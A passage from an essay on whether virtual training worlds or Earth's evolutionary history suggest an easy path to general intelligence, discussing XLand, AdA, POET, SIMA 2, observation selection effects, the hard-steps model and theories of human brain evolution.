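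The final agent scored on 95% of the test tasks, which only required achieving its goal for one of a game's 900 steps. Stooke and colleagues looked into the remaining tasks and found that no human could have scored on them either. Some, for instance, required the agent to make an uncooperative opponent hold an object. The share of steps on which an agent achieves its goal is a better measure. On a selection of the hand-written tasks, the trained agent managed 39% without any practice on the task and 77% after about 30 minutes of further training. An agent trained from scratch for the same 30 minutes managed 9% and never scored on most of the tasks.

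That is much better transfer than the hide-and-seek agents showed. In one hand-written world, the agent had to reach an object on an upper floor with no ramp leading up to it, a situation that could not occur in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, used a gadget to freeze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues offer two explanations. The agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or it may have had a habit of moving things around when it was stuck. That habit is useful in many XLand tasks, but it doesn't involve planning to build a ramp.

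The agent's failures are at least as informative as its successes. When a chasm separated it from its goal, it walked in and got stuck, because its training worlds had no pits without a way out. It could improvise one ramp but could not climb several floors when each needed its own ramp. In another task, the agent had to get a second player onto a certain floor. That player would follow it anywhere, so the agent only had to walk there, but it never discovered this. After 30 minutes of further training on an easy version of the task, it consistently led the other player there.

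The network also contained a component designed around the logical structure of XLand goals, which compared how promising the alternative ways of meeting a goal were. Performance fell by roughly 30% when the researchers replaced this component with a more ordinary design. Ngo's argument assumes learners without strong built-in biases, but this network had one that suited its environment.

### AdA

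Ngo associates general intelligence with the ability to learn new tasks quickly, among other abilities, and DeepMind designed its next agent, AdA, to do this. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules to XLand about what happens when objects come near each other. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube might appear in their place. The rules were often hidden from AdA, so it had to experiment to discover them.

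AdA attempted each task several times in a row. The world was reset between attempts but AdA's memory was not, so it could use what it had learned in earlier attempts. Its weights did not change during a test, so any improvement came from an ability to learn that it had acquired in training. The main version had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. Software kept selecting the tasks on which AdA's score seemed furthest below the best possible score.

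AdA improved with repeated attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On most of 30 hand-written tasks outside the training set, its scores rose from attempt to attempt at least as steeply as those of human players. The humans had complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison of how fast scores rose is more trustworthy than any comparison of how high they were. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which almost never comes up in XLand.

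Bauer and colleagues then varied the size of the task pool. Agents trained on 25 billion tasks did better on new ones than agents trained on 200 million, and the gap was wider for the larger of two networks. They suggest that large networks are especially likely to overfit a small pool. This fits the example with units of complexity, since a larger network can hold more narrow skills before a general one becomes the better option. A pool of 200 million tasks can count as small because the tasks were combinations of 4,000 landscapes with 50,000 games, and many of them must have been nearly the same. When the researchers made the worlds simpler but kept the number of tasks the same, larger networks helped less.

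Some of the results support Byrnes's argument that when an environment seems to teach too little, the problem can lie in the learner. A plain recurrent network, an older design that carries a running summary of what it has seen, could not adapt to these tasks. A transformer of the same total size could, and so could a recurrent network with an added attention mechanism, which lets a network look up particular moments in its past. A transformer with 265 million parameters did worse from scratch than one with 23 million, but overtook it after starting with a period of imitating the smaller network. The tasks were the same in each case, so the improvements came from changing the learner or its starting point.

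Training on a large collection of tasks failed only partly in the way the hard paths hypothesis would suggest. AdA tests hypotheses in worlds it has never seen, so it learned more than a separate trick for each training task. But its abilities are limited to what XLand covers. It cannot read a sentence or receive a goal that the coding scheme leaves out, and even inside XLand it fails mostly on the kinds of task that the generator seldom produced. Showing it human demonstrations helped on some tasks but could not make up for the limits of its training tasks.

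### Worlds that keep changing

Whether AdA counts as narrow depends on which tasks are considered. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) defines one model as more general than another, relative to a given set of tasks, if it reaches a minimum standard on more of them and does at least as well as the other model on every task where the other reaches that standard. By this definition, AdA is more general than AlphaStar on XLand tasks, but neither is more general than the other if the set also includes StarCraft.

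Jiang and colleagues argue that every fixed simulator limits how general an agent can become. Reinforcement learning has many methods for encouraging exploration, but within one simulator they only change which of the possible experiences an agent has, and how often. They can't add experiences that the simulator can't produce. On this view, XLand is still a fixed simulator, though a very large one with adjustable landscapes.

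Collecting more data as the agent goes along does not solve the problem by itself. Jiang and colleagues imagine a digital assistant that shops online and happens to find good deals on Amazon. It visits Amazon more often, so most of the new data for its training comes from Amazon, so it becomes better at using Amazon and earns more reward there. Eventually it goes nowhere else, however good the prices are on other sites. In mathematical terms, its settings θ* satisfy

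θ* = argmin over θ of E[L(Z, θ)], where the data Z come from D(θ*)

Here D(θ*) is the data an assistant with settings θ* collects, and L is the loss. These settings are already the best possible for the data they produce, so further training doesn't change them. The commuter who never leaves before 7:50 is in a similar position, because she collects no evidence about the roads at 6:45.

Their remedy is a second search, outside the first, that keeps finding or inventing environments. A new environment is good if the agent does not yet fully succeed in it and can learn from it efficiently, and if its solution does not conflict with what the agent learned elsewhere. XLand's task selection applied rough versions of the first two conditions, but could choose only among XLand tasks.

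Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, had already proposed something similar as part of a larger programme. He wants an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn the network's design, the learning method and the environments, three things that people now mostly devise by hand. He considers environments the hardest of the three and the least studied. He thinks self-play cannot supply the environments needed, because the opponents improve but the rest of the world stays the same. Agents that play virtual football against each other, he argues, will not learn to write poetry or build flying machines, however long they play.

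Clune argues that defining intelligence and searching directly for environments that increase it would probably fail, for two reasons. First, a score for intelligence gives no guidance at the start, just as one could not breed intelligent life from bacteria by selecting those with the best results on an IQ test. Second, the score can reward changes that lead to a local optimum. He points out that nobody would have invented the microwave oven by paying engineers to heat food a little faster each year, since the technology came out of research on radar.

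Clune prefers a search with no fixed target, and he and his colleagues built a small one called POET. It begins with an easy obstacle course and a simulated robot that learns to cross it. The program copies the course with small changes, such as a wider gap or a taller stump, and keeps the new course unless it is too hard for all of the current robots or too easy for any of them. The robot that does best on the new course then trains there, while training on the old course continues. Robots also occasionally move between existing courses. In many cases a robot was stuck with a mediocre way of crossing its course until one from another course replaced it and, with more training, did much better. This is a real example of the effect of adding task B in the toy landscape, where practice on one task provided a way around a ridge in another.

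POET could vary the roughness of the ground and the size of the gaps and obstacles, but could not produce a door, a game of chess or a sound. Clune acknowledges this and suggests using a neural network to generate the environments, since a network can in principle represent any environment. In an early test, such a generator produced training images that a person would not recognise, and a second network trained on them learned to classify handwritten digits four times as fast as one trained on real digits.

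That experiment had a definite target, though. For a search without one, Clune says he does not know how to score the generator, and he concedes that the space of all environments may be too large to search. The hard paths hypothesis is therefore a problem for the generator too. If few environments offer an easy path to general intelligence, a generator that can produce any environment will mostly produce useless ones unless its score steers it towards those few. Clune's fallback is to confine the generator to a physics simulator based on our world, which would bring back some of the human design he hoped to avoid.

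Jiang and colleagues' argument also has a gap. They say that a process which keeps exploring new environments, and keeps the solutions it finds, will become increasingly general. That is almost bound to be true by their definition, because they measure generality by the number of tasks an agent can do. An agent with ten thousand unrelated skills would be more general than one with nine thousand, even if neither could cope with a task unlike those it had learned. Endless exploration would give the learner more and more tasks, but the learner would still have to find what they have in common.

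### What did the worlds teach, and what did the language model bring?

In August 2025 Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, a neural network that can generate more varied worlds. It turns a written description into a scene that a user can move through, and computes each new image in response to the user's actions. Nobody programs the landscape or the physics. The scenes remained consistent for only a few minutes, and the range of possible actions was small.

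In November 2025 Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in three-dimensional video games by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. The company reported that SIMA 2 could also do this in games it had not been trained on and in worlds that Genie 3 had just generated. This looks like the breadth that XLand agents lacked, since commercial games differ from one another far more than XLand tasks do.

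But some of that breadth came from Gemini, the Google language model at SIMA 2's core, which had already trained on an enormous quantity of text and images. That data covered axes, trees and campfires, so SIMA 2 did not have to discover by experiment what an axe is for in a new forest survival game. AdA's first teacher, by contrast, started with random weights, so all of AdA's information about the world came from XLand.

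Training in games taught SIMA 2 to connect instructions with key presses and mouse movements, using recordings of human players and descriptions of what they were doing. It then practised in new games without human demonstrations. The games gave it new experience, but a Gemini model proposed the tasks and estimated how well it had done. In XLand, researchers had to build a generator and a filter to find tasks worth attempting, while SIMA 2 relied on the judgement of a model that had learned from human writing.

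Two comparisons would help separate what the games contribute from what the pretrained model contributes. One is to train the same agent in the same games without the pretrained model, which would measure what the games can teach on their own. The other is to test the pretrained model on problems unrelated to games, before and after it trains in them. A large gain would suggest that the games had improved its general abilities. Success in an unfamiliar game can't show this, because the model may use general knowledge it already had and learn only the controls from the game. SIMA 2 therefore gives little support to the idea that virtual worlds offer an easy path to general intelligence, though it is quite good evidence that they don't have to teach an agent everything.

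### Is a rich virtual world cheap to build?

If existing worlds are too simple, one option might be to build a more complex one, but people who have debated the idea online disagree about how much this would cost. Some think that the complexity of the real world was crucial to the evolution of intelligence and would be hard to match in a simulation. One commenter disagreed, citing the cost of Minecraft, a game in which players dig up, combine and build with many kinds of material. He estimated that it took at most about 25 programmers ten years to develop, and noted that one person wrote the core of the game in his spare time over about two years. He thought that a small, competent team with $10 million to $100 million could build a world about as complex as the one in which our ancestors evolved, perhaps including special chips to run it.

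Twenty-five programmers working for ten years is 250 years of work, which would cost $50 million at $200,000 per year. A large AI developer could easily afford that.

The sum measures the effort of writing the software, but not whether the result rewards intelligence in small enough steps. Minecraft is much richer than XLand, and researchers have proposed it as a training ground. But Bauer and colleagues note that it does not give them control over the whole simulation, which limits how smoothly they can vary the tasks. They used a plainer world in which tasks change gradually from one to the next. The experiments with EQU show why one might choose such a world.

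Software that is good enough for human players may also be too faulty for training. People put up with glitches, but a learner that plays hundreds of millions of games will find them and exploit any that raise its score. Besides surfing on boxes, some of the hide-and-seek agents learned to shield themselves with boxes and run out of the play area. Each such fault adds a narrow solution that may be easier to reach than the one the designers intended. A richer world has more rules that can interact in unforeseen ways, so the work of testing it probably grows faster than the work of writing it.

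Richer worlds also take more computation to simulate. Even if each of AdA's 100 billion training steps took only a thirtieth of a second of game time, they would add up to more than a century of play. XLand was simple enough for the researchers to simulate that much experience, but a world that needed ten times as much computation for each moment would need ten times as much for the same training. That is modest compared with the computation needed to simulate a planet, but it pushes designers to leave things out without knowing which omissions are safe.

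This ignorance seems to me a larger obstacle than the price of programming, and the Minecraft comparison does not address it. The commenter may well be right that $50 million would pay for a world with a given list of features. But if easy paths are rare among plausible designs, a developer who could afford ten such worlds would probably build ten that fail. Generating worlds with a model such as Genie 3 could make each one far cheaper to build, but the developer would still have to train an agent in each world long enough to find out whether it learned anything general.

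## Does the fact that humans evolved show that the path is easy?

Designers can only guess whether a new virtual world will select for general intelligence, but Earth, which nobody designed, did produce it. Natural selection has no foresight and is very inefficient, yet it turned single cells into people. If such a process could produce general intelligence, perhaps the path to it is easy.

The roboticist Hans Moravec began arguing along these lines in the 1970s. He compared artificial intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people could do it, and he thought natural examples of intelligence should give us "great confidence" that engineers will soon match them. Chalmers (2010) was more cautious in *The Singularity*. He argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and that if evolution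 can do this, people can probably produce human-level AI "before long", by which he meant within centuries.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break the argument into smaller steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, then producing human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
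4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before too long.

Premise 1 is well established, and Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant premise 4. Premise 3 relies on engineers being good at searching for designs. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, points out that planning and theory let people achieve supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are hard for evolution. However, evolution had far more time. Shulman and Bostrom add that optimism about engineers needs evidence of its own. Someone optimistic enough would not need the evolutionary argument, since they would expect engineers to solve even the problems that defeat evolution.

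Another version of the argument replaces premise 3 with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat evolution's search. Whether that is true depends on how much computation the search would take. Both versions need premise 2, which is the questionable premise.

### Every civilisation finds that it evolved

Sonar evolved on Earth, and Shulman thinks it is sensible to infer that four billion years of evolution would produce it on a typical living planet. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it here. He thinks the same inference is suspect for intelligence, because we would find intelligence in our own past however hard it was to evolve.

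This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers. LessWrong's *Observation selection effect* compares it to a telephone poll in a country where only the rich have phones, which would overestimate average wealth. Similarly, a planet where intelligence never evolved has nobody to report the failure. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* lists some of the lucky accidents that may have led to us, including a moon that steadies the Earth, a giant planet that deflects comets and the unlikely chemistry that produced cells. Every other intelligent species would have them in its past too.

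Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to human-level brains. So most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. Under "Hard Intelligence", workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life does. In both cases, all civilisations will discover that evolution produced their ancestors.

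These two descriptions combine a claim about the landscape with a claim about how often intelligence arises, but one claim can be true without the other. Suppose that brains improve easily wherever cleverness is an advantage, but that it is an advantage in only one habitat in a trillion. Intelligence would then be very rare in nature, as the hard paths hypothesis predicts, but engineers who built the right habitat would get it easily. So even if we knew how rarely intelligence evolves, we would need to know why it is rare to judge how hard it would be for engineers to evolve it.

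### Are we a random sample?

Philosophers have two main ways of reasoning about evidence that only observers can have. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should treat yourself as picked at random from your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among. Suppose that echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers like us, and that you initially consider both figures equally likely. A random observer is 100 times as likely to find echolocating animals on their planet if the higher figure is right, so finding them on Earth makes that figure 100 times as likely as the lower one. Finding intelligence on your planet has no such effect if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, because all of them find it.

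Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence that many observers exist. Shulman illustrates this with a radio show that flips a coin, then calls one random telephone number if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is about 100 times as likely as heads. Supporters of SIA treat existing as similar to getting the call. It is debatable how much this comparison proves, because people who aren't called still exist, but there are no people who failed to exist.

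Suppose we start by giving equal probability to two hypotheses: that intelligence arises on 1 in 10 life-bearing planets, and that it arises on 1 in 10^1000. Suppose also that the universe is large enough to contain civilisations either way. The odds in favour of the easier hypothesis are then:

SSA: (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1) = 1

SIA: (0.5 × 10^−1) ÷ (0.5 × 10^−1000) = 10^999

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) leaves the odds even because, under both hypotheses, every evolved observer finds that intelligence evolved on its planet. The self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it predicts, which moves the odds to 10^999 to 1 in favor of the easy path.

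The harder hypothesis is plausible only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. If there were only 10^24 life-bearing planets, then under the harder hypothesis almost certainly none of them would have a civilisation, so the existence of even one would be overwhelming evidence against it, with or without SIA.

Critics object that SSA's answer depends on the choice of reference class. If the class included every animal, and animals were equally common under both hypotheses, members of a civilisation would make up a far larger share of the class under the easier hypothesis. SSA would then favour that hypothesis by about 10^999 to 1, just as SIA does. It seems odd that the result should depend so heavily on whether animals such as mice count as observers. SSA also leads to the Doomsday Argument, according to which humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect,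 because we would be unlikely to find ourselves near the start of a very long history. Several philosophers developed SIA to avoid that conclusion.

SIA troubles critics because it makes ordinary evidence almost irrelevant. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that biologists find evidence making Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence. A believer in SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false. SIA also implies that the universe certainly contains infinitely many observers like us, if we initially gave this any positive probability. In a discussion of *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, one commenter replied that this is a reason to be careful with infinity, not a fault in SIA.

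Even SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution, because it counts only observers whose evidence matches ours. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, few civilisations would find themselves, as we do, on a planet already 4.5 billion years old. We also see no aliens, so SIA favours explanations in which civilisations are common but rarely spread between the stars. Advanced civilisations might also run conscious computer simulations of people like us, and these could greatly outnumber the originals. The number of observers like us would then depend mainly on how much of the universe's matter was made into computers. Once civilisations were common enough to use most of that matter, making intelligence easier to evolve would add few observers. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence arising some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system,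 but not with anything like 1 in 10^1000.

Others say that neither principle is needed, because we can update on the evidence using Bayes' theorem alone. On this view, we should work out how probable each of our models of evolution makes the facts we observe, given that we are looking from a planet with a civilisation, and reweight the models accordingly. One advantage is that this draws attention to facts that could have been otherwise, such as the existence of octopuses. But the disagreement between the principles then becomes a disagreement about how to describe the evidence. The odds in the example stay even if the evidence is that a civilisation exists somewhere, but become 10^999 to 1 if it is that a civilisation arose on this particular planet, picked out in advance. Conditioning on a random planet with a civilisation is much the same as using SSA with civilisations as the reference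 class.

### Clever animals on other branches

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence, and everything it required, evolved at least once among our ancestors, but this guarantee doesn't extend to other branches of the tree of life. So if an ability evolved separately in several lineages (convergent evolution), it is unlikely to have needed extraordinary luck each time.

Shulman and Bostrom mention octopuses, corvids and elephants. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later developed extensive central nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. The line leading to crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out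 of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

These cases count against the idea that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever brain. The octopus case rules out memory and tool use as the great barrier, which we might otherwise have suspected. This should lower our overall estimate of how hard intelligence is to evolve, though other possible barriers remain.

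However, these animals share a lot of history with us. The wormlike ancestor already had neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once. The ancestor may also have had some less obvious advantage. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had. A similarly obscure mechanism might have made several lineages unusually good at evolving intelligence. Crows share even more with us, since birds and mammals both inherited a vertebrate brain. Their intelligence evolved separately from ours only to the extent that the circuits behind it developed after birds and mammals split.

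Animals can share lucky surroundings as well as lucky anatomy. If the extinction of the large dinosaurs removed an obstacle to bigger brains on land, crows and elephants benefited from the same accident as we did. Octopuses might still be a separate case, but there are fewer independent examples than clever species.

Another caveat is that similar behaviour can come from very different algorithms. The algorithms in a crow's brain might work well on a crow's problems but, like those in a chess program, be no use as a starting point for algebra. In terms of the toy landscape, several lineages may have reached the narrow solution without getting any closer to the general one.

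Octopuses and crows are also still far less intelligent than people. The biologist Ernst Mayr noted that, of roughly 50 billion species that have lived on Earth, only one evolved human intelligence. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that many different routes might lead to intelligence, so the total probability could be high even if each route was unlikely. Our being alone is also weaker evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve than it looks. Humans came to dominate the niche for tool-using animals and have caused mass extinctions, so the first species to reach this level may usually prevent others from following. Most civilisations would then find themselves without equals, even if intelligence were fairly easy to evolve.

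Shulman draws three possible conclusions from animal intelligence. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, there may be a hard step between clever animals and humans, or the common ancestor may by luck have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. We cannot tell from convergent evolution which is correct.

### Hard steps and Carter's coincidence

The date when humans appeared is also evidence. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable for complex life in roughly another billion years. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that it is strange that evolution took about as long as the planet had available. The speed of evolution and the lifetime of a star depend on different processes, so intelligence might typically take a tiny fraction of a star's lifetime or many times longer.

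Carter reasoned that if intelligence typically evolved in a tiny fraction of the time a planet stays habitable, we should have appeared much earlier. If it typically takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, it never evolves on most planets, and on the few where it does, it tends to appear late. Since we appeared late, he concluded that intelligence is very unlikely to evolve on any given planet.

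Carter supposed that evolution must pass through a small number of "hard steps". In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he defines a hard step as one that is unlikely to happen in the time available. Candidates include the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, and the complex cells that make up plants and animals. Each step can happen only after the one before it, and then has the same small chance of happening each year. The chance of completing n such steps by time t is therefore roughly proportional to t^n.

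For planets that complete all n steps within a habitable lifetime T, Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average date of step m as:

average date = mT / (n + 1)

With four steps, the average dates are one fifth, two fifths, three fifths and four fifths of the way through the planet's habitable lifetime. Humans appeared about four fifths of the way through Earth's habitable lifetime, so four steps fit well. Carter first thought Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun kept burning steadily, about 10 billion years, and so proposed only one or two steps. Later estimates of a shorter lifetime led him to raise the number to five or six.

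If the model is right, the timing also rules out a path to humans with hundreds of hard steps. With seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did, which agrees with a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson. With 100, the figure would be about 1 in 5 billion.

But we can learn almost nothing from the model about how hard each step was. Hanson explains this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average without the time limit, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. In one successful attempt, the three hardest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. Anyone who needed ten hours for a single lock ran out of time and isn't in the sample. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock that normally took a million years would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average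 in a successful attempt.

If evolution needs four steps that each take 100 billion years on average, a planet that is habitable for 5.5 billion years has about a 1 in 3 million chance of completing them. If each step took 10 trillion years on average, the chance would be about 1 in 300 trillion. The planets that succeeded would have almost exactly the same history in both cases.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, approached the problem from the other direction. They assumed four transitions (the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) and estimated how long each would normally take. They began with a prior that gave equal weight to every order of magnitude, from less than the time a bacterium takes to divide up to enormous spans. To correct for the selection effect,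 they divided the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all four transitions would happen in time:

adjusted likelihood = P(observed dates) / P(all four transitions in time)

As the average waiting times increase, both probabilities fall towards zero, but their ratio approaches a positive constant. The dates therefore cannot rule out any waiting time as too long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the transitions would probably take longer than Earth's lifetime on average, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. They think there is a substantial probability that intelligence arises on fewer than 1 in 10^24 habitable planets.

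This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is SSA, which treats us as a sample from the successful planets and is why we divide by the chance of success. SIA would multiply by that same chance, which would cancel the correction. The second is the prior. The dates are almost as likely under an absurdly long waiting time as under a long one, so the probability of absurdly long ones depends mainly on how far the prior extends.

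Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defend a wide prior by considering transitions that need a rare combination of parts. A protein made of 300 units could fold into more than 10^285 shapes, and a blind search for the right one would take far longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins usually fold within seconds because their energy landscape slopes towards the right shape like a funnel. Natural selection could not have created such a funnel before life began, so the origin of life might have been closer to a blind search.

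The likelihood of later transitions depends on whether the intermediate stages were useful. Some researchers think that selection improved human language gradually, while others think language arose suddenly. If language needed a specific combination of genes that were useless separately, its evolution could have been extremely unlikely. Similarly, in the two EQU experiments, digital organisms evolved the hardest operation only when simpler ones also earned rewards.

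The model also makes it harder to explain why we orbit a star as large as the Sun. Smaller stars are more common, and their planets can stay habitable for longer, so life there should be much more likely to complete the hard steps. According to *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019), we would be unlikely to orbit a yellow star under the model unless planets that always keep the same face to their star are uninhabitable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept a similar prediction, that planets around the smallest stars are uninhabitable. Finding complex life on one of these planets would be strong evidence against the model.

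### Did Earth simply take a long time to become suitable?

Carter could not think of anything that would have delayed the evolution of intelligence on Earth, so he rejected the idea that it evolves quickly. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, say that Earth scientists can easily identify a cause of delay. For about the first half of Earth's history, the air contained almost no oxygen, and the levels that people need became reliable only about 400 million years ago. On this view, humans appeared late because the planet was unsuitable for them during the first 91% of its history.

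Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps were unique. When a step seems to have happened only once, biologists often infer that it was improbable, but there are other explanations. Earlier examples may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The first organisms to take a step may have filled the available niche and prevented others from repeating it. Life may also have destroyed the conditions in which it began, since photosynthesis added oxygen to the air.

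Biologists long treated the origin of chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight, as a unique event more than a billion years ago. Then they found that the amoeba *Paulinella* had acquired similar structures from different bacteria, only about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, no one would recognise them as a second case.

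Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their alternative requires that the changes in the environment were likely, and they acknowledge that if the rise of oxygen was a fluke, there would still be hard steps, but they would be geological. The rise of oxygen also depended on photosynthesis, so even if the environment changed slowly, we would still need to ask how likely the biology was.

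Watson accepts that the environment caused long delays but keeps some of the hard steps. He adds the total delay, Δ, to the average date of the last step:

average date of last step = (nT + Δ) / (n + 1)

With a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years and a total delay of 1.5 billion, the best-fitting number of steps falls from four to between two and three. He suggests that the earlier steps were oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells. He counts the appearance of humans as the last step because he sees no fundamental obstacle to a technological species having appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Oxygen may reduce that period to 400 million years, but this is still a long time for land animals to have gone without inventing technology. This delay could mean that the last step was hard, or only that it was slow.

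Astronomers may eventually be able to test these ideas. If Mills and colleagues are right, many Earth-like planets that are old enough should have oxygen-rich air. Watson expects such planets to be so rare that we will almost certainly not find any.

### Which steps would engineers have to repeat?

Most of these disputes matter less to engineers than to astronomers, because engineers already have electricity and computers and do not need to reinvent photosynthesis or the complex cell. Even if both were extremely unlikely to evolve, that would be no reason to expect artificial intelligence to be difficult, so the relevant part of evolutionary history begins with nervous systems.

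The timing evidence is fairly encouraging about the later stages of human evolution. If there were four hard steps and the last was the appearance of humans, the model treats each of the other three as equally likely to have fallen at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that at least one fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is then about 0.4%. For the 560 million years since our last common ancestor with octopuses, it is about 33%. Convergent evolution makes it less likely that a hard step lay between that ancestor and a fairly clever brain, but neither kind of evidence rules out a hard step at the very end.

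The model also cannot detect one kind of difficulty that matters for the hard paths hypothesis. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that most designs scale badly and whichever design comes first occupies the niches in which a better one might have developed. Most planets would then get stuck at a local peak. The few that happened to start with a good design would have much the same history as Earth, so we could not infer from the dates how often planets get stuck.

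Engineers have better ways than evolution does to escape such a trap. They can notice that a design has stopped improving and try another, or arrange a smoother series of tests. They can also study the nervous systems that did scale. But they may not know which features of those systems mattered, and an artificial network could lack the property that made our ancestors' brains easy to extend.

The evidence moderately favours a passable route from simple nervous systems to the abilities of a crow or an octopus, at least under Earth's conditions. That makes the most extreme form of the hard paths hypothesis less plausible. Engineers would most like to know about the rest of the route, from there to human-level intelligence. Ours is the only species known to have completed it, and because of the selection effect, we can't tell from our own case how much luck was involved.

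## Which features of our ancestors' world selected for general intelligence?

Crows and octopuses show that a fair amount of cleverness can evolve more than once, but only our ancestors went on to language, mathematics and science. Perhaps something in their circumstances made the difference and a designer could copy it. Ngo lists ten candidates: large groups, the calories in cooked meat, coordinated hunting, sexual selection (including the possibility of infidelity), long childhoods with close parental ties, the benefits of teaching, the benefits of noticing when others break rules, dexterous fingers, vocal ability and sharp senses.

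He argues that if we became generally intelligent only because all of these factors came together in the right way, an environment that produces general intelligence in AI will be hard to design. Because we understand human evolution poorly, he also expects that factors missing from the list mattered just as much.

The argument depends on how many of the conditions were necessary. Suppose each of the ten occurs independently in one lineage in five. All ten would then occur together in about 1 lineage in 10 million, but if any three were enough, about a third of lineages would qualify. We cannot determine which of these is closer to the truth from a list of conditions that plausibly helped.

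A designer who knew all the conditions that selected for general intelligence would not have to wait for them to occur together by chance. But there may be a condition that nobody has thought of, or one that nobody knows how to build.

### Three accounts of the human brain

Biologists have mostly approached the question through brain size, because fossil skulls preserve it and we cannot test the intelligence of extinct ancestors. The human brain has tripled in size since the australopithecines, our relatives of a few million years ago, and is now almost six times as large as expected for a mammal of our weight, according to *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018). *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) reports that the brain uses about 20% of an adult's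 energy at rest and up to about 66% of a child's. Larger brains must therefore have brought some benefit that made up for the energy they used.

McElreath (2018) sorts the explanations for large human brains into three kinds in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, a commentary on the 2018 work. The ecological explanation is that large brains helped with problems such as finding food. The social explanation is that they helped with competing and cooperating with other members of the species. The cultural explanation, which combines the other two, is that people learned from one another how to deal with their surroundings, and bigger brains let them learn more.

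The ecological account suggests that a designer should build a world full of hard physical problems, the social account a world full of other agents, and the cultural account a world where skilled agents are worth imitating.

This research is about brain size, and none of it measures general intelligence. The two can differ, since an elephant's brain is much heavier than ours and a large brain could in principle hold a great many narrow skills. The studies are evidence about what may have made bigger brains advantageous, but we need a separate argument that the same factors favoured general intelligence.

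### Fruit, leaves and company

The social account was the leading explanation for about 20 years, largely because primates that live in bigger groups tend to have a bigger neocortex (the brain's outer layer) relative to the rest of the brain. DeCasien, Williams and Higham challenged it in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), using a sample of more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies (World Economic Forum, *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet*, 2017). They classified diets by whether a species ate leaves, fruit, both, or animal protein as well, and measured social life by group size, social system and mating system. After allowing for body size and how closely the species were related, they found that diet predicted brain size but the social measures did not. Fruit-eaters had bigger brains than leaf-eaters.

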